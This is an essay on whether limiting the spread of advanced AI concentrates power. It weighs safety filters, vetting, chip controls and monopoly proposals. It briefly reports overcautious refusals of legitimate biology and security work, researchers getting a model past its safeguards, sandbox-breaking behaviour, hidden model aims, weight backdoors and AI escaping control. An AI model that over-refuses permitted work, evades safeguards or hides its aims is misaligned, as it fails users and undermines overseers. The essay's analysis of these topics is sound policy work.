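In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand. This is one of the few numerical estimates of the risk. He argued that past totalitarian regimes softened because new leaders did not share the old ones' convictions, and because people could compare their lives with life in freer countries. Technology might remove the first cause, for example by keeping a leader alive much longer, and a world government would remove the second.

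Caplan's 5 per cent covers a thousand years, which is about half a per cent a century if the risk is spread evenly. People sometimes quote it as the chance for this century or as a forecast about AI. Caplan was thinking mainly of other technologies, such as genetic screening for personality, and he admitted that he was guessing. If AI makes such a regime possible at all, much of the risk may fall in the next few decades.

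His conditional estimates are more informative. If the number of independent countries does not fall, he puts the chance at 0.1 per cent, and if it falls to one, at 25 per cent. On these figures, keeping many countries independent matters more than any technology he considers. A policy that left one government with the only advanced AI would therefore be very risky, even if it did not formally abolish any country. (Forethought's verdict on a single AI project comes up in "Comparing the expected harms".)

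Amodei is less reassured by a large number of countries. He imagines several powers that cannot defeat one another, each ruling a population that has no powerful AI of its own and so cannot rebel. Caplan's second restraint might fail even without a world government, because people who get all their news from their state's AI system may never learn how others live. But the rival powers would still have a reason to broadcast to each other's citizens and shelter each other's dissidents, as rival states did in the Cold War.

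80,000 Hours describes an argument, which it does not find persuasive, that a dictator who could never lose power might treat his subjects better. Dictators torture and censor partly because they fear losing power, so he would have less reason to do either, and AI might make his subjects rich. But he could still be cruel out of spite or ideology, and his subjects could do nothing if he or a successor decided to treat them badly.

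## What restrictions cost law-abiding users

Restrictions on advanced AI affect ordinary users from the first day, even if the few people who control it never abuse that control. A vaccine researcher gets a worse answer than the model could give, and a security consultant has to show a company his passport before it will help with his work. The reply to the charge that restrictions concentrate control assumes that these losses are smaller than the harm the restrictions prevent. The size of the losses depends mainly on the method of restriction.

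### Mill on poisons

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill uses the sale of poisons to discuss the problem of limiting everyone in order to stop a few. He argues that a government could rightly ban poison if people bought it only to commit murder, but they also need it for innocent purposes, and a ban would affect them too. Mill thinks the freedom at stake is the buyer's, not the seller's. Arguments about open weights often concern a developer's right to publish, but on his view the users' loss matters more.

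Mill accepts warning labels on poisons because no buyer can want to be ignorant of what he is buying. He opposes requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase because it would make poison always expensive and sometimes impossible to get for legitimate uses. He prefers a register, which would take honest buyers a few minutes and leave evidence against a poisoner. The seller would record the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, exactly what he bought, and what he said it was for. A buyer without a prescription might also have to bring a witness.

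Mill also distrusts crime prevention in general, because a government can truthfully say that almost any freedom makes some crime easier. Howard's argument about general-purpose models has the same basis.

A register deters by threatening punishment, so it won't deter an attacker who expects to die. If one release of a pathogen could kill millions, a record that helps the police find the culprit comes too late. Mill's preference for a register is therefore convincing for capabilities that can do only limited harm, but much less so for the most harmful ones.

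In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill argues that anyone may stop a person who is evidently preparing a crime, and that the law may put special restrictions on someone convicted of drunken violence. But he opposes limiting the number of beer-houses to reduce temptation, because that inconveniences everybody on account of the few who would drink too much. An AI company that wants to follow this advice has to identify the few users who would misuse its models.

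### Ten attackers among 100 million users

Suppose an AI service has 100 million users, ten of whom are planning an attack. Its filter catches 99 per cent of attackers and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It therefore flags about 100,000 innocent people and about ten attackers. The chance that a flagged person is an attacker is

A × s / (A × s + (N − A) × f)

N is the number of users, A the number of attackers, s the share of attackers the filter catches, and f the share of innocent users it flags. In the example, the chance is about 1 in 10,000. Raising s to 100 per cent would hardly change it. Innocent users outnumber attackers ten million to one, so the result depends almost entirely on f and on how many people the filter screens.

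A filter that covers only a narrow topic examines fewer people and leaves nearly all users unaffected. Suppose 100,000 users ask about modifying viruses, and all ten attackers are among them. With the same error rates, the filter would flag about 100 innocent people. But the false positive rate, f, would probably rise, because a vaccine researcher's questions resemble an attacker's much more than a cook's questions do. If f were 10 per cent, the filter would flag 10,000 innocent people. Most of them would need the answers for their work, so they would lose more than the average person flagged by a broad filter.

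The company could also check flagged users before refusing them. If human reviewers cleared 95 per cent of the innocent people and recognised 90 per cent of the attackers, the company would refuse about 5,000 innocent people instead of 100,000, and stop about nine attackers instead of ten. At ten minutes a case, the work would occupy about ten full-time reviewers for a year, and they would have to read what 100,000 innocent people had written.

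| Filter | Innocent people refused | Attackers refused | Innocent people per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users, 0.1% wrongly flagged | 100,000 | 9.9 | About 10,000 |
| Narrow topic, 0.1% wrongly flagged | 100 | 9.9 | About 10 |
| Narrow topic, 10% wrongly flagged | 10,000 | 9.9 | About 1,000 |
| All users, with a human check | 5,000 | 8.9 | About 560 |

The table is based on one check per person, but real filters check every request. If someone makes 1,000 requests a year and the filter wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of them at random, he has a 63 per cent chance of at least one false flag. In practice, the filter would repeatedly flag the same people by mistake, such as biologists. An attacker who rephrases a question 100 times, with a 1 per cent chance of success each time, also has a 63 per cent chance of getting past the filter. He can keep trying after each refusal unless his account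 is closed.

Low odds that a flagged user is guilty don't by themselves make screening unacceptable, though critics sometimes treat odds of 1 in 10,000 as decisive. Nearly all the bags that airport staff search belong to innocent people, and most travellers accept the search because it takes only a few minutes. The same odds would be intolerable if a flag led to an arrest.

### What classifiers cost

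AI companies filter requests and answers with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block anything that seems to belong to a forbidden category. Amodei reports that classifiers make up close to 5 per cent of the total cost of running some of Anthropic's models. If prices keep falling 13-fold a year, as Roodman and Bye found, a 5 per cent drop in prices takes about a week. So the expense is a small burden on users, although Amodei worries that it could tempt companies to drop their classifiers and undercut competitors who keep them.

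Wrongly blocked requests are a larger burden, and some of these blocks are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless. This "safety margin" makes harmful requests less likely to get through, and an attacker who finds a small gap in the classifier usually reaches only harmless material.

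The margin was unusually wide for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company at first blocked the model from answering almost all biology questions and had a less capable one answer them. Building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months for all users, including those who never ask about biology.

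According to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, Anthropic said that Fable 5 handled 95 per cent of cases without passing them to another model. It passed on the other 5 per cent or about that, which is fifty times the error rate in the screening example. Nearly all of those requests presumably came from people who meant no harm.

The company has since reduced the number greatly. In August it cut rerouted biology questions by about 85 per cent. The next version, Fable 5.1, interrupted programming sessions over cybersecurity about 60 per cent less often. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in early tests of Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, blocks fell by about another 60 per cent in cybersecurity and 40 per cent in biology. Combining these figures, which come from different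 tests, gives a rough estimate that about a sixth of the original cybersecurity blocks and an eleventh of the biology blocks remain.

Anthropic says that the newest safeguards are as robust as the previous ones. If it is right, many of the summer's blocks resulted from an early release and were not necessary for long-term safety. Greater accuracy explains only part of the improvement in cybersecurity, because Anthropic also began to let Fable look for flaws in software, which it had previously blocked. It continued to block requests to write code that exploits those flaws.

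Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* includes a rough measure of how much Fable 5.1's safeguards hinder programmers. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Mythos scored 60.9 per cent and Fable 55.8 per cent. Chance may account for some of the difference, but the safeguards probably account for most of it.

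### Refused work in biology and security

Fable now answers most everyday questions about symptoms and test results, but professional biologists have gained much less. In August, Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, because it passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks.

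A better classifier can't fully solve this problem, because useful and dangerous work often begin the same way. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure collapse.

Tests of Mythos 5.1 give some idea of what biologists lose when they cannot use it. The model designed proteins to bind to 12 targets, and nearly 50 per cent of the designs worked, compared with 10 to 15 per cent in typical work today. A laboratory with the typical success rate has to make three to five times as many designs for each one that works. The loss is smaller if publicly available models also beat the typical rate.

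Scientists complained soon after Fable 5 came out. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to work at Anthropic, mocked it for turning away people who use AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic then agreed to alert users whenever it rerouted a request to a weaker model. Without the alert, a scientist may trust a poor answer because she doesn't know a weaker model wrote it. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* reports that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task. In Axios's *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models said his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of these interruptions.

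The most disruptive restriction in security came from the government. On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable did not return until 1 July, so all its users lost access for almost three weeks.

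The government had acted after learning that Amazon researchers could get Fable to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic later found that several weaker models, including the open model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter against the restriction. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security and had seen Amazon's findings, said the researchers' requests were for defensive work. She also warned that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

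Her warning was at least partly right. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine programming.

This evidence shows that restrictions have interrupted a lot of legitimate work, but not how much of it went unfinished. Some users will have managed with the weaker model or gone to a competitor. The figures on blocked requests also come from Anthropic, which benefits if its safeguards look precise.

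### Identity checks and tiered access

A company that can't judge a request by its wording can ask who is making it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes this arrangement for its newest model. Everyone can use the version with strong safeguards, called Fable, and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The rules for security work are in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which has three tiers:

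| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to intrusions, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

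Individuals have to show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their business registration number and confirm that they have certain security measures, such as replacing access keys every seven days. To qualify for the middle tier, a small testing firm without recognised credentials needs at least two certified testers and a business registration at least a year old. Approved users may still find permitted work blocked.

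These requirements are a nuisance for a security company, but they cut the number of people with access to the unrestricted model from many millions to a much smaller group whose names the model's provider knows. The checks also work like Mill's register, because a vetted user who attacks somebody has already identified himself.

Business customers outside the programme can get some of the benefit without the checks by using Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a service that scans their code for flaws and tracks whether they have fixed them. It resembles the narrow service that Howard objects to. Claude Security may be enough for a company that only wants to repair its own software, but it is of little use to a researcher with an idea that the service's designers didn't anticipate.

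### Removing dangerous material from training

Developers can also try to keep a dangerous ability out of the model. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. The Next Web reported in October that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous Kimi model had scored 33 per cent, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement. One likely reason is that a model very good at programming can work out a lot about hacking by itself.

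This method doesn't require users to show a passport or let a company read their conversations. It also works on open-weight models, where a company's classifiers and identity checks do not. However, a defender who downloads the model gets the same reduced ability as a criminal and can't apply for the rest. Either of them could retrain the model on hacking material, which takes some skill and effort.

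The test measured how much hacking ability the model lost, but not how much less useful it became to people who write secure software and need to know how attackers work. In biology, where Hendrycks and colleagues have proposed the same approach, a model that had never read about dangerous viruses might also be less useful to doctors and vaccine researchers. Removal is therefore most attractive for material that few people other than attackers need, such as instructions for making a virus more contagious.

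### Objections to vetting

Vetting favours people who already have credentials or a suitable employer. Independent researchers can't get beyond the lowest security tier. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to certain American organisations, so a laboratory in Nairobi could not have used it, however good its reasons. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a discounted plan open only to senior researchers at universities and non-profit institutes and to members of their laboratories, though anyone doing research can apply for free credits. Mill protested to the Home Secretary about a cruder rule of this kind in 1851, when Parliament considered allowing shops to sell arsenic only to men. The final law dropped the clause but kept a register of sales.

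Defenders of tiered access can answer that the realistic alternative was to keep the public out entirely, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Anthropic's customers can now use Fable, which has the same abilities in most fields, and they benefit when vetted users repair software that everyone relies on. This is a good defence of having tiers, but it does not justify rejecting an applicant for his nationality or employer if he could pass the same checks as everyone else.

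Privacy is a harder problem. Anthropic generally requires members of its security programme to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse. An AI service's records may cover a person's work, health and political opinions, so a thief or a hostile government could learn far more from them than from a Victorian shopkeeper's register of poison purchases.

Anthropic offers businesses a system that stores the data on computers the customer controls. By default, the customer's own staff do any human review. Automated checks can still look for misuse without Anthropic keeping everyone's conversations, so screening and privacy do not always conflict. But the system is for businesses, not independent researchers, and it is weakest when the customer is the attacker, because its staff do the reviewing.

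The third objection is that a company decides who counts as legitimate. Konwinski accepts that many leaders of AI companies are thoughtful people, but argues that good intentions are not a system of government. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and that OpenAI also vets researchers for a less restricted model. Access could let some security firms build products that others can't match. Anthropic itself sells a security product, so it may compete with firms that need its permission. It can withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees a violation of its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic makes that decision too.

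Someone has to decide, though, and companies know more than most regulators about what their models can do. Pharmacists and suppliers of DNA also have to judge their customers. Anthropic publishes its criteria and accepts evidence from outside bodies, such as testing accreditations, which limits favouritism. A rejected firm can also apply to OpenAI. These are good reasons to let companies run the checks, but not to give them the final decision. An independent appeal would protect honest applicants and do very little for attackers. (The power that companies and officials gain by granting access comes up in "Whether limiting spread requires concentrated control".)

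### Attackers who go elsewhere

A restriction on one model does little good if attackers can use another that is just as capable. Howard makes this objection about determined attackers, and the release of GLM-5.3 strengthens it. Security researchers similarly told Axios in June that Chinese developers and state-backed hackers were unlikely to give up tools that American defenders had lost.

Supporters of restriction can reply that not all attackers are determined. Someone who has a violent impulse and a chatbot on his phone may give up after a refusal. He would need expensive hardware to run a large open model, or a company willing to run it for him. Restrictions are also more useful while the best closed models are ahead of open ones, although that lead currently lasts only months.

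The reply is sound, but it makes the case for restriction depend on how many attackers would switch to another model. In the screening example, suppose seven of the ten would switch and do as much harm. The filter still flags 100,000 innocent people but prevents only about three attacks, so it flags about 34,000 innocent people per attack prevented, up from about 10,000. If all ten would switch, it prevents nothing. Once an equally capable open model is easily available, a company that keeps blocking the capability is mostly restricting its honest customers.

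### When a restriction is proportionate

Courts in many countries use a proportionality test when a law limits people's rights. They ask whether the law has a legitimate aim, whether it helps achieve that aim, whether a milder measure would work as well, and whether the benefit justifies the burden.

If each of the 100,000 wrongly flagged people loses time worth $20, the total loss is $2 million. A filter that prevents three attacks is then worthwhile if the expected damage from each is more than about $670,000. Petty fraud would not reach that threshold, but an attack with even a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 10,000 people would, since that is ten expected deaths. If the flagged people are scientists who each lose $2,000 worth of work, the threshold rises to about $67 million. Ten expected deaths would still exceed it, because American regulators value a life at more than $10 million.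 These figures are illustrative, and a real estimate would have to include the patients who wait longer for a drug.

For AI, a restriction is proportionate if it meets five conditions:

1. The expected harm from the attacks it prevents is greater than the total loss to everyone it affects.
2. A substantial share of attackers have no equally good substitute.
3. A milder measure, such as keeping records or checking flagged users, would not prevent nearly as much harm.
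4. It covers as narrow a range of requests as current methods allow, tells people when it has affected them, and gives legitimate users a practical way to get full access.
5. Someone reviews it regularly and lifts it when the first four conditions no longer hold.

Blocking anonymous requests for help with making a virus more contagious probably meets the first three conditions. Whether it meets the fourth depends on how easily a virologist in any country can get approval. Blocking almost all biology questions failed the fourth condition as soon as a more precise classifier was ready, and Anthropic then replaced the old one. The suspension in June failed the second and third, because weaker models could do the same work and correcting the classifier solved the problem.

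Blocks on writing exploits are harder to judge. They met the second condition more clearly in June, before GLM-5.3 was available, than they do now. They may still stop careless or impatient criminals. But each new open model of similar ability weakens the case for them, unless closed models have gained more dangerous abilities by then.

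## Whether limiting spread requires concentrated control

Howard's argument that safety rules concentrate power is much stronger against a project that gives one government the world's only advanced AI than against a filter that sometimes wrongly refuses virologists. Such a refusal delays a virologist's work, but it doesn't help anyone take over a country. A government with the only advanced AI might be able to take over several countries, and its officials could defend the project with the same warnings about engineered viruses that are used to justify the filter.

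### From a filter to a world police force

The table lists six proposals for limiting spread, roughly in order of how much power they create.

| Proposal | Who gains power | Which power | What could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on particular capabilities | AI companies, government testers | To refuse a request or a customer | Competitors, published rules, an independent appeal |
| Security for model weights | AI companies, agencies that vet their staff | To decide who may inspect or copy a model | Outside auditors, protection for whistleblowers |
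| Tracking of AI chips | Chip-exporting governments, chip makers | To know where chips are and, in some versions, to switch them off | A rule that several bodies must agree |
| A single national project | One government and the project's managers | To use the best AI before anyone else | The legislature, courts, rival states |
| A joint monopoly of great powers | Probably the United States and China | To forbid everyone else to build advanced AI | Mainly each other |
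| Preventive policing with global governance | Police forces and a world authority | To watch everybody and step in before a crime | Constitutional limits, but no outside rival |

A national project, a joint monopoly and worldwide policing all concentrate control. Safeguards, security for model weights and chip tracking create smaller powers, which a country can divide among different people. How small these powers are depends on the details of each measure.

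### Filters, weights and chips

Hendrycks and colleagues propose three nonproliferation measures, which they call AI security, information security and compute security.

AI security means safeguards on the model itself. A company can use filters, identity checks and "circuit breakers" that interrupt the model when its internal processing concerns weapons. Each safeguard will sometimes fail, and the others are meant to catch what it misses. Governments would have to test the safeguards, because much of what governments know about weapons of mass destruction is classified.

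Hendrycks and colleagues prefer liability to licensing. They argue that good practice changes every year and that most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. Under their proposal, courts would presume a developer partly responsible if somebody used its model to do great harm, such as by making a weapon of mass destruction. This answers much of Howard's objection, because courts would rule on harm after it happens, rather than decide in advance who may build a model as a licensing board does. Howard also favours liability, but he would put it on the person who misuses the model.

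Liability has two weaknesses here. First, no developer could pay for a catastrophe that killed a million people, which would come to $10 trillion at roughly the value American regulators use, $10 million per death. Second, a developer that publishes weights can't monitor their use afterwards, so insurers might refuse to cover the developer. Liability could then end the publication of capable models even if no legislature had voted for a ban.

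Information security protects weights from thieves and from employees who would leak them on principle. Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to be free to run thorough background checks on applicants and security agencies to share what they know, including about dismissed employees who seem to pose a high risk. Only staff who need the weights for their work would have access to them.

These steps make theft harder, but they also make it easier for a chief executive to hide something from his staff. In the experiment by Marks and colleagues, the auditors who found a model's hidden aim had access to its weights and training data. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that companies could announce that they have built backdoors into their weights, so that a thief who used the weights would be exposed to attack. The announcement might be a bluff, but if it were true, honest customers would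 rely on a system with a hidden weakness known to a few employees, which is uncomfortably close to a secret loyalty. Outside inspectors can reduce the problem, and Bengio would give trustworthy researchers access to the code under technical controls that stop them from taking it away.

Compute security treats AI chips somewhat like enriched uranium. A seller would need a licence that names the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, and officials would confirm that old ones had been destroyed. These rules would apply Mill's idea of a register for poison sales to companies. A chip could also calculate its location from how long signals take to reach it, accurately enough to show which country it is in.

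Some versions go much further. Hendrycks and colleagues describe chips that stop working unless the provider regularly renews their permission, and Bengio mentions chips that run only code approved by an authority the parties have chosen together. A government that can switch off a data centre's chips, rather than just locate them, has leverage over every hospital and bank that depends on them. An American president who could switch off data centres in France or India could use that power in a trade dispute that had nothing to do with terrorism.

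A different design could remove much of that power. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, considers requiring large-scale AI hardware to get weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep running. The signatures would work for every device or for none, so the bodies could pause all the hardware but couldn't single out one country or company. He would want this only if liability proved too weak. The design suits an emergency but would do little against ordinary smuggling, because officials would need to disable particular chips.

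Chip controls can also fail entirely, because a published model may soon run on an ordinary computer. Stopping people from using a model they already have might require monitoring home computers, whereas tracking a few thousand data centres does not.

### Nonproliferation without a monopoly

Hendrycks and colleagues support all three measures but reject a monopoly. They criticize a US congressional commission's proposal for a "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence. They picture a desert compound filled with chips commandeered by the government and staffed by researchers, many of whom would have to be Chinese nationals. The compound would be visible to satellites and within reach of missiles. They argue that China would not wait for the United States to finish, so the project would lead to sabotage or war. A shared international laboratory is a gentler variant, but they note that policymakers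 have shown less interest in it.

They are just as critical of having no limits. They describe people who oppose chip controls for fear of concentrated power and a possible world government, and call that strategy neither credible nor coherent. Their table compares low, medium and high levels of control, and they recommend the medium level throughout. For example, they want mandatory testing and clear liability rather than nationalisation or no government involvement, and want dangerous models to be held by several responsible states rather than by one state or everybody.

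Their position is good evidence that someone can take misuse by many people very seriously without wanting a monopoly. It is weaker evidence that their programme would prevent abuse by a few. They reject the national project mainly because it would provoke rivals and might lose control of its AI, and neither reason is about protecting citizens from their own government. Several states could still each hold dangerous models and use them to repress their own people.

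One proposal for sharing power inside a country is for the state to give every citizen a key to a portion of its computing power, which only that citizen could activate or lease to others. People who no longer had labour to withhold could withhold their computing power instead. The idea is attractive, but it works only if the government can't cancel the keys, and whoever runs the data centres can presumably cut off the electricity.

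Bengio wants limits on publishing the weights of future AI systems, and thinks elected governments, not chief executives, should set them. Since only a few organisations will be able to afford to train these systems, he would require them to accept outsiders on their boards, including independent scientists and representatives of civil society and other countries. They would also have to disclose what their models can do, though not necessarily how they made them. He expects poorer countries to join a treaty only if it shares the benefits of AI and forbids using AI for economic domination.

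His approach separates holding a model from having authority over it. Three companies could store the only copies of a dangerous model while a much larger group decided how the companies could use it. Banks work this way to some extent, since few people have keys to a vault and the bank that owns it can't spend the contents. People who favor having fewer AI systems sometimes suggest the same thing when they propose that a legislature vote on the priorities of a government's AI, instead of everybody being given a dangerous system.

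Boards can fail, however. OpenAI's directors used their formal power to dismiss its chief executive in 2023, but he was back within five days. An outside director who depends on the company's staff to explain its models can't easily tell when the staff are misleading her. Shared authority constrains managers only if the people who share it can see what is happening and can stop it without the managers' help.

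### If one weapon is cheap and unstoppable

The best case for accepting a monopoly is in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* Its author works on limiting the spread of AI and presents it as a question to test his ideas. His argument has five steps:

1. Advanced AI will make some extremely destructive weapons cheap.
2. No defence will work against at least one of them.
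3. The threat of retaliation fails once many people have such a weapon.
4. Training costs keep falling, so enforcement has to reach more people every year.
5. Somebody must therefore stop the spread early, and needs a decisive advantage over everyone else to do it.

He expects the United States and China to nationalise the first laboratories to build superintelligence and then to stop anyone else from building it, perhaps by taking over the supply chain for chips. The public could still use AI, but only after the two governments had removed or locked the dangerous abilities. A patient might get a new drug designed by a superhuman medical researcher that would refuse to design a pathogen. (Whether life under such a monopoly would be tolerable is a question for "Comparing the expected harms".)

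The argument is hard to dismiss because a single threat without an adequate defence is enough to support it. Suppose AI makes ten kinds of catastrophic weapon possible, and defenders have a 90 per cent chance of finding an adequate answer to each. If the chances are independent, defenders have only a 35 per cent chance of answering all ten. The author's main candidates for a threat without an adequate defence are AI that escapes human control and mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules, which immune systems might not recognise. Hendrycks and colleagues say that mirror bacteria would be very difficult to create, but that leading researchers have already called for a halt to the work.

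Similar reasoning leads Bostrom to an even larger remedy. To be able to stop any invention that lets individuals kill hundreds of millions of people, he argues, civilisation would need real-time surveillance of the whole world, in some cases set up before the invention exists. He says this does not settle whether such surveillance is desirable, because other considerations also matter. He also lists narrower measures that would protect against some inventions, such as requiring background checks in certain biological laboratories, or having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs to own a synthesis machine. People who quote him as an advocate of total surveillance tend to omit these narrower measures.

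The LessWrong argument is weakest where it infers a need for monopoly from the need for enforcement. Enforcement requires somebody stronger than whoever wants to build the weapon, but nearly every government is already stronger than a lone attacker or a small company. The argument's examples are the International Atomic Energy Agency, sanctions, and the bombing of Iranian enrichment plants. The first two involve many countries acting together, and none required one or two governments to control all nuclear technology. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and many more have reactors.

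He could answer that one uncooperative country would be enough to ruin such an arrangement. That is true if the weapon is as cheap as he supposes, and a monopoly would then have to coerce that country. So the argument holds only if the weapon is cheap, no defence works, and too few countries can agree to prevent it. Nobody has shown that all three conditions will hold, but if they do, the conclusion is very hard to reject.

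The author is right that defenders may have to stop every kind of attack, but the monopoly he proposes would also have to survive every year and every change of leader. If it has a 1 per cent chance each year of losing control of its AI, leaking it or falling to a tyrant, the chance of at least one such failure in 50 years is about 40 per cent.

One commenter on *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* started from the same premises but concluded that cheap offensive weapons would be a good thing. He argued that ordinary people won political power when firearms let a peasant kill a knight, because rulers respect only those who can hurt them. His example of the alternative was North Korea, where the regime can threaten its enemies with nuclear weapons but citizens have nothing to threaten the regime with. He also doubted that a terrorist cell could ever defeat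 an army, though it could harm one.

The commenter is right that people without any leverage depend on their rulers' kindness. But a contagious disease can't be aimed like a rifle, so it kills the oppressed along with the oppressor. Even guns are not reliable protection, since Iraqis owned a great many under Saddam Hussein. Citizens can also hurt a ruler by striking or refusing to obey, which doesn't require giving each of them the means to destroy a city. The citizens' computing keys, if they worked, would preserve this kind of leverage.

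### Defence and a research commons

Buterin's *My techno-optimism* (2023) offers the best-known alternative to both monopoly and unlimited spread. He calls it "d/acc", short for defensive acceleration, though the "d" also stands for "decentralised" and "democratic". He argues that people should speed up protective technologies and prefer those that need no central authority. Examples include cleaner indoor air, quick tests for new diseases and software with proven security properties. A good air filter makes a family safer from a new virus without requiring them to give a government any information about themselves.

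*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* argues that this approach can't work because spending on defence must grow exponentially as threats and attackers multiply, while spending on attack grows only linearly. For example, releasing two pandemics at once would be much cheaper than preparing for both. And a country that perfected missile defence could still lose its capital to a bomb in a shipping container.

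He doesn't derive the exponential, and it seems too pessimistic. Even if every threat needed its own defence, the cost would rise only in proportion to the number of threats, and some defences cover many threats at once. Filtered air, for example, protects against any airborne pathogen, including two released together. His examples show that defence can cost far more than attack, which makes d/acc a gamble for the worst weapons, but they don't show that it fails for the others. Each good defence against a threat removes a reason to restrict models, so even people who expect to need a monopoly eventually should want defences first.

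A mixed strategy would distribute advanced AI widely while building up defences. It is more likely to work if the leading models are only slightly ahead, as they are now, because no holder can then overwhelm the others. If one project pulled far ahead, better air filters and safer software would not protect anybody from it. Filters also take years to install, and nobody can recall published weights, so somebody has to keep a dangerous model unpublished while the defences are built. That is a temporary monopoly or something close to it, much like the adaptation buffers Toner proposes.

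Konwinski is more concerned with who gets to do research than with weapons. He points out that the universities behind many of the early breakthroughs can no longer study the best systems. He proposes a research commons, funded by governments, philanthropists and companies, with enough computing power and access to leading models for independent scientists to work at the frontier. He compares it to the early internet, whose designers chose open protocols when large telecommunications and computing companies would have preferred closed ones. He admits that the commons could not match the largest companies' budgets, but hopes this would push its researchers towards ideas those companies overlook.

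A commons of this kind would not have to publish everything. A thousand scientists could examine a dangerous model on the commons' own computers, much as astronomers share telescopes. More people could then notice a secret loyalty or an exaggerated safety claim. Konwinski says that openness at all costs is not the answer, but he doesn't explain who would decide what the commons may release. If the commons trained a model that could design a pathogen, its managers would face the same choice as Anthropic's. A commons would add an independent holder of frontier models, which helps against abuse by a few people, but it would leave open how to prevent misuse by many.

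### Weak encryption and the NSA

A dispute over cryptography in late 2026 tested these ideas on a real secret. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, working separately, had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so a software patch can't remove them. Both companies had told the US government and were consulting it about what to disclose and when. They said the findings posed no immediate threat and did not affect the post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers.

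The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps to protect American ones, had become involved months earlier. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that in the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told officials that they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics of breaking encryption. The administration asked them to pause, partly because it feared that China would steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story based on two anonymous sources, says that all three paused, Anthropic in October and Google in November.

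There is a good case for a short period of secrecy, because criminals and spies could use the details at once, while banks and governments need time to change their systems. Unlike with an engineered plague, a defence already exists. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, reports that the companies had expected their own move to take several more years but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

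Anthropic was also selective about what it kept secret. It withheld a finding that somebody might exploit, but on 30 November it published other results its AI had found that nobody could exploit. These concern lattices, the mathematical structures behind one of the main families of post-quantum encryption. According to *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), using the results against today's systems would take quantum computers of astronomical size.

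Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure of this kind but objects to slowing the research itself. People trust an encryption method because many experts have tried to break it and failed, and she doubts that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of laboratories. The security expert Christopher Soghoian, quoted by Geo News, made a similar point, saying "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Goldwasser's company sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that.

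The facts of the case support them, since two companies made such discoveries independently within a few months. A third could do the same, and one of the Reuters sources cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. The NSA also faced the same problem as Szilard in Bostrom's story of the easy nuclear bomb. It could not persuade the world to change its encryption without revealing that something was wrong with the old kind, and by making its announcement on 2 December, it showed every rival where to look.

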